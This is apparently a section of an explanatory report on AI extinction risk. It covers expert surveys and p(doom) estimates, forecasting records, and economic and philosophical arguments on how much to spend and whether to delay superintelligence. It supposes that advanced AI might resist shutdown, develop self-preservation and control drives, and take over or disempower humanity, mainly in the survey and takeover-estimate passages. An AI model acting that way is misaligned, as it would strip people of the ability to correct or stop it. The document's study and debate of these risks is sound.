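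Money and reputation affect the sceptics too. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when Meta's leaders declined to sign the 2023 statement, and his new company needs investors who think language models are not enough. Marcus and Newport have often argued against exaggerated claims about AI, so it would be awkward for them if the most extreme claim turned out to be true. On the other side, Marcus estimates that people who warn of doom have raised close to a billion dollars. Some safety researchers would also have to find other work if the danger disappeared. Employees with shares have a reason to praise their company's technology, but also a reason not to frighten governments into stopping it.

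### Why some who give warnings go on building

According to The Decoder, LeCun sees only two explanations for why Amodei warns about AI while building it. Either Amodei is "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or he has a "huge superiority complex" and thinks only he can be trusted with the technology.

Coxon gives a more charitable explanation. He thinks people at Anthropic understand the danger but fear that less responsible companies would take their place. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% with a careful company in the race and 12% without it. Someone who believes these numbers can honestly warn about the 10% and keep working there. But nobody can check the 12%, and the company has reason to exaggerate it. Several companies may each believe they are the most careful, though at most one can be right. Coxon thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI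 and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

One way to judge sincerity is to look at what people give up. Coxon gave up his shares. Anthropic's record is mixed. It abandoned a commitment in its safety policy in February, according to The Next Web. But in his latest essay, Amodei described steps that Anthropic has taken on its own and set out what he wants from AI legislation (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*).

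People can also join a race for sincere reasons and keep going after it has ended. Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb joined because they feared Germany would build one first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany would not. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

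## What surveys and probability estimates show

The people who warn of extinction in public may not be typical of their field. Several teams have therefore asked larger groups how likely it is, and the typical answer has ranged from under 0.5% to 25%. Much of the difference comes from whom the teams asked and exactly what they asked about.

### What AI researchers answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in October 2025, reports the best-known survey. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered.

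The researchers asked nearly all respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures.

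Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 5% | 41% |

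The second row is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end humanity, so it can't be likelier than all of them together. But the medians exaggerate the inconsistency. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more goes from slightly under half to slightly over half.

None of these questions separates extinction from other permanent disasters, so the 5% is an estimate of existential catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, admits that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead people, because some respondents had other outcomes in mind.

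Only 15% of the people invited took part, and the others may think differently. But whatever they think, about a thousand researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, which is enough to refute the claim that hardly anyone who works on AI takes the danger seriously.

The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. The mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, although respondents put the date by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task 13 years earlier. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, ran it again in 2024. In her *FAQ*, written after the 2023 paper came out, Grace still describes the 2024 results as "coming soon".

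*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In October 2023, only 35% of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. Opinion may well have shifted, but favouring a slowdown is not quite the same as feeling optimistic about one. Neither survey result is an estimate of the probability of extinction.

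### Why only 3% called it their main worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from a team at University College London, seems to contradict these findings. It analysed 4,260 responses from people who had written AI papers, collected in June and July 2024. Respondents were asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and answered in their own words, and the team sorted the answers into about fifty categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%.

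The 3.4% figure is low partly because related answers were counted separately. Another 4.0% of the answers were about alignment and control, and 1.0% were about disempowerment, which are parts of the same argument. Together the three categories make up 8.4% of the answers, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. That would put the subject among the top few worries, though far from a majority.

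The 5% and the 3% don't conflict, because the 5% is a probability and the 3% is the share of people who ranked a worry first. Suppose each of a hundred researchers thinks there is a 5% chance that AI ends humanity and a 95% chance that fake videos distort elections. If they all name the likelier problem as their main worry, their median estimate of the chance that AI ends humanity is 5%, but none of them ranks it first. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the London team valued the answers as a picture of present worries, not as predictions.

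Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in their survey. They listed eleven possible problems and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, and 86% of respondents said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh.

The two results are still hard to reconcile. A 5% chance that everyone dies amounts on average to about 400 million deaths, and hardly anyone expects misinformation to kill that many people. Someone who believed the figure would presumably put extinction first. Perhaps the researchers in London's survey were thinking about the next few years, or perhaps many researchers who write down 5% don't believe it firmly enough to worry.

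### Whether the questions were loaded

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complained that the AI Impacts questions were loaded towards existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects to how the questions are framed. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

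Grace replies in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, which makes it unlikely that many annoyed sceptics quit. Half of the respondents got questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Her best evidence comes from people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was also 5%, so that figure can't be due to people who were already campaigning about the danger.

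This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take the survey. It is a weaker answer to Dietterich, because a leading question can influence everyone who reads it. Someone who has never thought about human extinction still has to give a number, and may write "5%" to mean only "unlikely".

There is some evidence that this happens. In a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave probabilities of extinction from AI nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace points out that, to her knowledge, nobody has repeated this result, and that a person who meant one in a million would round to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly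 higher numbers. This is somewhat reassuring, but some of them may have thought a lot about it because it frightened them.

The same researchers' forecasts of AI progress also depended heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be better than people at every task, the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Such a small change in wording moved the answer by 69 years, so these forecasts are not precise measurements, and the same caution applies to the 5%.

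The London survey is no more reliable. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which is the share of invited people who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, because only 4.3% of those invited ended up in the analysis. AI Impacts got a higher response rate in its own survey, partly because it paid participants $50 each.

### Leaders, specialists and superforecasters

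Other groups have given very different numbers. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a conference on the subject. In 2022, Karger and colleagues held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has newer estimates from a panel of AI experts.

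| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | An "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, with no time limit | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
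| Existential-risk specialists in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute), if progress is slow | May–June 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| The same experts, if progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

The safety leaders' 25% is about 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38%. But the safety leaders were asked a broader question, which included disempowerment and did not limit the cause to AI. If all of the 25% came from AI takeovers and, as Ryan Greenblatt estimates, a quarter of takeovers led to extinction, the chance of extinction would be about 6%, still 16 times the superforecasters' figure.

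Most of that remaining gap is probably due to who was surveyed. Few people spend their careers on existential risk unless they already think it is high, and those who think it negligible are seldom invited to conferences about it. The leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and they were not all estimating the same outcome. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment a serious possibility, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another did not count it as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence after today's humans were gone.

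The spread in the tournament was far greater. Seven participants put the probability of extinction from AI at exactly zero. Among the others, the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%. The specialist groups were also small. Only 15 existential-risk specialists took part, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI specialists' median ran from 0.49% to 10%.

Estimates of the chance of an AI "catastrophe" are easy to mistake for estimates of extinction, but they can cover much smaller events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A failure in the financial system could cause losses that large without killing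 anyone. One Forecasting Research Institute question set a lower threshold of at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from an AI-driven event, which the median expert thought 62% likely by 2050.

### What a p(doom) figure can mean

People in the field use "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom", to mean a person's own estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It expresses a degree of confidence, not a measured frequency. An insurer can use records of many similar drivers to estimate that a driver has a 5% chance of an accident this year, but there are no comparable records of species that built a superintelligence. Someone whose p(doom) is 10% considers the catastrophe about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. Hinton, who has given such numbers himself, calls them guesses.

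Averaging many guesses about extinction risk doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. A crowd can estimate the weight of an ox quite well because everyone can see the ox and their mistakes partly cancel out. People estimating the risk from AI are all guessing about systems that don't exist yet, and many of them have read the same articles, so their mistakes are less likely to cancel out.

But a numerical guess is still informative. Two people might both call extinction "unlikely" when one puts the risk at one in ten and the other at one in a million. Numbers also let other people check for consistency, since nobody can sensibly put the chance of extinction at 10% by 2040 and 5% by 2100. Grace argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to rush or regulate a technology already depends on a guess about its dangers.

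Surveys can ask people to compare the risk with what they would tolerate, instead of asking for an exact figure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to keep pursuing global leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence, supported the survey. The result does not show whether these experts think the risk is high or have little tolerance for it.

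A single outcome won't show whose p(doom) was right. If humanity is still in charge in 2100, both the person who said 10% and the person who said 0.1% will have expected that. There is also no run of similar cases to check the estimates against, as there is for weather forecasts.

The nearest substitute is forecasters' record on AI progress, which is poor. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026) and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel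 about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems, but within three years it was producing such theorems by the hundred.

This track record doesn't cover predictions of extinction. A superforecaster can underestimate a company's revenue and still be right that humanity is very hard to kill. But mistakes about the speed of AI progress matter if faster progress is more dangerous, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel believes. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress will be either slow or rapid, and that the chance of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, as the panel estimates. Someone who thinks rapid progress is only 10% likely should put the total risk at 2.8%. If the events of 2026 persuade them that it is 80% likely, the total triples to 8.4%, although they have learned nothing new about how AI might kill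 people.

People don't always see more danger when they expect human-level machines sooner. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 expected them sooner than those surveyed in 2022, but gave a lower average probability of an extremely bad outcome.

### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Their opinions tended to cluster into two views. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off one that behaved badly, and that talk of catastrophe was generally exaggerated. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

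Safety researchers and academics disagreed sharply about whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9. This is close to the disagreement over Dung's first premise, and it matters because someone who believes an AI can always be turned off has little reason to worry about its goals.

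Field suspects much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. In the survey, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) People who knew such concepts better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

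This is far from proof that ignorance causes scepticism. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about alignment. A sceptic could even argue that ignorance causes worry, since the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

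Field also ran a small experiment that tests the explanation more directly. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. Five minutes of reading is little time to change someone's mind, and only 87 people reached this part of the study. But if people were sceptical only because they had never met the arguments, one would expect the warnings to have had more effect than the news article.

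The two camps also overlap. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and often hears others put it at 50% could sensibly hold both views.

Part of the disagreement is about whether artificial general intelligence will be built. Among the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, about 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The relative difference is large, but even in the first group, most researchers worried more about something else.

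Risk estimates also depend on how people expect society to react. Optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agreed that faster progress would be more dangerous, because governments and the public would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. More data about AI models won't settle that disagreement, because the answer depends on politics.

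### The public

Many Americans are worried too. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll, taken shortly after the warnings from inside Anthropic, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In a Data for Progress poll reported by Common Dreams, 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported a bill that would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. But the public was less pessimistic than the experts and superforecasters about the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The public gave it a 35% chance, the experts 62% and the superforecasters 70%.

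## How much would be lost, and what it is worth paying to prevent it

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If there is a 1% chance that AI kills them all, the expected number of deaths is 8.2 billion multiplied by 1%, or 82 million. Lowering that chance from 1% to 0.9% would save 8.2 million lives in expectation.

The 8.2 million lives saved are an average. In practice either everyone dies or nobody does, and most probably the effort makes no difference. Averages are easiest to defend when a gamble is repeated many times, as it is for an insurer, and extinction can happen only once. But the figure also means that the chance of being killed falls by one in a thousand for each person now alive, and people buy smoke alarms for a smaller reduction in risk than that.

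The 1% figure is an example, well within the range that surveys have found. These calculations cover only extinction. Permanent disempowerment might kill nobody, and the loss of people's control over their own future is hard to measure in lives.

### What people now alive should be willing to pay

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to work out a sensible budget without counting future generations. He starts from the roughly $10 million that American government agencies use as the value of preventing one death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than the country produces per person in a year (about $85,000). Avoiding a 0.1% chance is worth $10,000 per person, or about $3.4 trillion for the whole country.

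Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a death risk of roughly 0.3%. He admits there is little evidence that 4% was the right amount.

How much to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's main case, the world faces a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, his model gives an ideal budget of 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran the model ten million times with randomly varied assumptions. The average budget was 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

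These budgets look too high by Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The model appears to include the cost of only one year of spending instead of ten. If all ten years are included, the same assumptions give a budget of zero for a 1% risk and about 8% of GDP a year for a 5% risk.

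That zero isn't a good reason to spend nothing on a 1% risk, because it depends on a guess about how well the spending would work. Spending $100 per American, or $34 billion, is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point. Jones's main case implies that it would lower the risk by a little under half that much, but nobody has measured the effect, and the first few billion dollars might reduce the risk far more than his formula allows. An American programme would also protect the other 96% of humanity, whose lives this calculation doesn't count.

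In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much existential risk a planner acting for all of humanity would accept in return for faster economic growth. Their answer depends largely on whether there is a limit to how good life can get. Suppose a person's life is worth 100 without advanced AI and at most 110 with it. Developing the AI is then worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is below about 9%, since 110 × 0.91 ≈ 100. If life with AI could be worth 1,000, the same reasoning would justify a risk of up to 90%.

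Growiec and Prettner think a limit is more realistic. With a limit, their planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might prefer not to build the technology if some risk always remained. Without one, enormous wealth can outweigh the danger, but the planner would still pay a lot for safety. They conclude that the world is spending alarmingly little on it. So even people who are optimistic about AI's benefits have a reason to pay for safety, because they have more to lose if AI goes wrong.

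### Three views of what makes extinction bad

Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. The death tolls differ by only 1% of humanity, but Parfit thought this difference mattered far more than the one between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years.

Some philosophers think that extinction is bad only because of how people die. It is terrible if they suffer or lose decades of life, but the empty world afterwards is not bad, since nobody is there to miss anything. On this view, if all couples freely decided not to have children, even because an AI had persuaded them by honest argument, humanity would end without anything bad having happened. An AI that killed everyone would still cause the worst disaster possible, with 8.2 billion victims. Their last days might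 also be worse than those of victims of other disasters, because they would know that nobody would be left to remember them or continue what they had started.

Parfit counts the lost future as a further evil on top of the deaths. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Some people who share Parfit's view care most about the happy lives that nobody would live. Others care more about music, science and other things that would end with us, and Samuel Scheffler argues that part of valuing something is wanting it to last. Someone can regret the end of music without believing that trillions of lives are at stake, so people who agree that the future matters can still disagree enormously about how much it matters.

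A few philosophers and environmentalists think a world without people would be better, either because coming into existence is always a harm, as David Benatar argues, or because other species would be spared from us. Almost all of them reject killing and want humanity to die out by having no more children, so they would condemn an AI that killed everyone, even if they preferred the resulting world.

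These views can lead to different policies. Suppose a government can either save 10 million lives for certain or cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. If only deaths count, the rescue is better, because cutting the risk saves an expected 8.2 million lives. If the lost future counts too, cutting the risk is better as long as that future is worth more than 1.8 billion lives, which is about the number of people born every fourteen years. Benatar would have an extra reason to choose the rescue, because a longer future for humanity means more births.

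### Counting everyone who might live

Longtermists think improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, largely because so many people could live in it. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another ten million years at a constant population, 500 trillion more people would be born.

Bostrom used a much larger number in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If a billion people live on Earth at any one time, for a century each, there will be 10¹⁶ lives over the next billion years. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, is then worth

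10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million. By this reasoning, a tiny reduction in the risk is worth more than almost anything else a government could do.

Even people who are very worried about AI find this hard to accept. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, recalls writing in 2016 that he would feel "extremely uneasy" if politicians took the claim literally as a guide to policy. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley point out that it would require democratic governments to reduce existential risk even if that meant extreme sacrifices for the people who elect them. They argue that governments don't need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. This argument is easier to defend, though the trouble with Jones's budget shows how much such an analysis depends on what the money can buy.

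### Thorstad's limit

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully, but still thinks figures like Bostrom's are far too high. He objects that longtermists often calculate as if an action today reduced the risk for the whole future, when it may reduce it only for a limited period. Humanity could survive this century because of that action and still die out in the next.

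In *High risk, low reward*, he works out what follows. Let *v* be the value of a century of human life, and let *r* be the chance of extinction in each century, which never changes. If humanity survives this century, it gets *v* for this century, has a 1 − *r* chance of getting *v* for the next, and so on. Surviving this century is therefore worth

*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v*/*r*.

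Now suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*. The chance of surviving rises by *fr*, so the gain is

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Since *f* can't be more than 1, even removing this century's risk entirely gains only *v*, the value of one century. The level of risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are both worth half a century. Halving the larger risk raises the chance of survival by more, but the future it protects is shorter on average.

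One century is still a lot, about 11 billion lives at today's population and life expectancy. Cutting a 1% risk by a tenth of a percentage point removes a tenth of it, which saves about 1.1 billion lives. That is over a hundred times the 8.2 million saved if we count only people now alive. If the risk is 20% in every century, the same cut removes only 0.5% of it and saves about 56 million lives. People who are more pessimistic about the future in general should therefore see less value in each point of risk removed, the opposite of what most would expect.

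Thorstad also considers a future that improves, with the value of each century growing as the square of its number, counting from this one. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 4.5 centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, but almost 50,000 if it is 0.2%. So a much better future can make the gain very large, but only if humanity is likely to survive long enough to enjoy it.

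The usual reply is that danger may be concentrated in our time. Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.1% in every century after that. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries, or 160 if the later risk is only 0.01%. But if the dangerous period lasts for twenty centuries, the gain is only 0.4 of a century with a later risk of 0.1%. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever happens and might do better to enjoy the time left.

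He doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. People may become wiser, or rich enough to spend more on safety, but he sees little reason to expect either change to reduce the risk many times over. Colonies on other planets would help against asteroids, but he finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that had conquered the Earth being "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

Thorstad deliberately leaves out an important possibility, that AI itself might end the dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, argues that humanity faces the risk from superintelligence only once, rather than every century. If superintelligence is impossible, or if people survive its arrival, it won't kill them later. A friendly one might also protect them from other dangers. This is a good reason to doubt that the risk from AI will stay constant, but the protection would have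 to last for thousands of years, and nobody knows whether it could.

Reducing risk now can still be very valuable even if a later fall in risk is unlikely. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century after two dangerous centuries. If it does, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16,000 centuries, so a 1% chance of that is worth 160. In an online discussion of his work, Thorstad granted that on many assumptions even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of this scenario would make the value astronomical. Whether his limit matters in practice therefore depends partly on how seriously people should take small chances of enormous gains.

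### Small chances of enormous losses

A scheme with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a future of 10¹⁶ lives has an expected value of 10 million lives, so by that measure it beats a vaccination programme that will certainly save a million. Most people would still choose the vaccines. Philosophers call letting tiny chances of vast gains decide everything "fanaticism", and there are good reasons to avoid it. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in a billion from one in a trillion, and if the smaller figure is right, the scheme's expected value falls to 10,000 lives. Someone can also invent a rival scheme with an equally tiny chance and an even larger reward.

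These reasons are much weaker when the chance of catastrophe is 5%. If that estimate is ten times too high, the true risk is 0.5%, which still means 41 million expected deaths among people now alive. That is alarming even without counting future generations. An engineer who thought a busy bridge had a 5% chance of collapsing would close it, and nobody would call this fanatical.

But 5% is the chance of the catastrophe, and the chance that any particular effort prevents it may be far smaller. Suppose a million people work on the problem and together lower the risk by one percentage point. On average, each of them lowers it by one in 100 million, which saves 82 lives in expectation, not counting anyone not yet born. Still, it may seem sensible to ignore a chance that small. That objection has little force against public spending, because a government deciding whether to pay all million people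 is choosing whether to lower the risk by a whole percentage point. It has more force against devoting a career to the problem, especially if nobody knows whether the work helps at all.

### What it costs to wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that life without superintelligence isn't safe either, a risk the calculations so far leave out. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including old age. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

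His simplest model considers only people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it at once then raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Few people would actually take such a gamble, and Bostrom also tries versions in which extra years matter less the more of them one already has.

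In Bostrom's basic model, waiting while researchers make the technology safer is worthwhile as long as each year of waiting reduces the risk by more than the share of people who die that year before they can benefit. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its level each year, the best wait is only about eight months.

But the model greatly exaggerates how many people die in the meantime. It turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, whereas the 62 million people who die each year are only about 0.76% of the world's population. The first year of waiting removes about two percentage points of risk. At the model's death rate, this barely makes up for the loss from waiting, but at the real rate it is worth more than three times the loss. The best wait at the real rate is roughly ten years. Bostrom's argument still holds for smaller risks. If the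 risk starts at 5% and falls at the same proportional rate, the first year removes only half a percentage point, and people now alive would do better not to wait.

Counting future people makes delay much easier to justify. If superintelligence would immediately save everyone who is now dying, a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths, and the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points to make up for them. If the future is worth another 82 billion lives, ten times the number of people now alive, a reduction of about 0.07 percentage points is enough.

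Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom leaves these people out, after years of work that made them central to the subject. He also thinks the model ignores what living people want, since most would reject a life of a thousand years if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030, and many care about what happens after their deaths. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he is appalled that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

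In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of ethics at a time and would not endorse this part as the whole truth. The paper's practical advice is also more cautious than the 97% figure. It suggests moving quickly until the technology is ready, then being prepared to pause before using it widely. He adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

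Consent would be hard to get because people's interests differ. Bostrom notes that someone old or seriously ill has more reason to hurry than someone young and healthy, who can wait for a safer version. A patient who agrees to an operation risks only their own life, but launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had decided to wait.

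## Whether to act now or attend to present harms first

Someone can agree that extinction would be an enormous loss and still think that preventing it can wait. People already use AI to make fake pornography of real women and to spread falsehoods, and hiring programs trained on past decisions can repeat old prejudices. The victims of these harms need help this year, and superintelligence may never arrive.

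### Why a future danger might need work today

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. After an airliner crashes, investigators look for the cause, and airlines correct it in their other planes. This would be impossible after a failure that killed everyone or left people unable to correct anything.

This argument is weaker if smaller failures come first and resemble the fatal one, as the Hugging Face attack may, but people would still have to act on them. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* describes a survey of foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. If the experts are right, a lot depends on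 whether the first serious accident is small enough to recover from.

Preparation is also slow. 80,000 Hours notes that about 50 years passed between the first scientific warnings about global warming and the Paris Agreement. That response took unusually long because almost every industry burns fuel. Governments acted faster to protect the ozone layer, agreeing on a treaty in 1987 after chemists warned of the danger in 1974. But even that took 13 years, and Evan Hubinger thinks there is a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade.

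Nobody knows how much time there is, but that is a poor reason to wait. Suppose the danger is equally likely to arrive in 5, 15 or 30 years, and preparing for it takes 10. People who start now will be ready in two of the three cases, but if they first wait 10 years to see how things develop, they will be ready in only one.

The drawback of starting early is that some of the work will turn out to be about the wrong kind of machine. For example, early worries about goals written as formulas hardly apply to the models that companies train now. Treaties and inspectorates depend less on how the machines are built than technical research does, so there is less reason to delay them.

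The British scholar David Collingridge described a more general problem in 1980. While a technology is new, it is easy to change but nobody knows what it will do. By the time people know, they depend on it, and changing it is expensive. AI companies may also become harder to regulate as they grow. Almost 70% of the experts in the Council's survey expected them to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035, and 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to build the most advanced AI by then. An agreement among dozens would be much harder to reach and enforce than one among a handful.

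### Scale, neglect and tractability

A problem can be urgent without being the best one for the next person to work on. 80,000 Hours compares problems by their scale, by how neglected they are and by how tractable they are, meaning how much progress extra effort brings. One common way to combine the three is to multiply them:

good done by one more person = (good done by solving the whole problem) × (share of it that 1% more effort would solve) × (percentage that one more person adds to the effort)

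The last factor measures neglect. One more person adds 1% to a field of 100 people but only 0.01% to a field of 10,000, where others have probably done the easiest work already.

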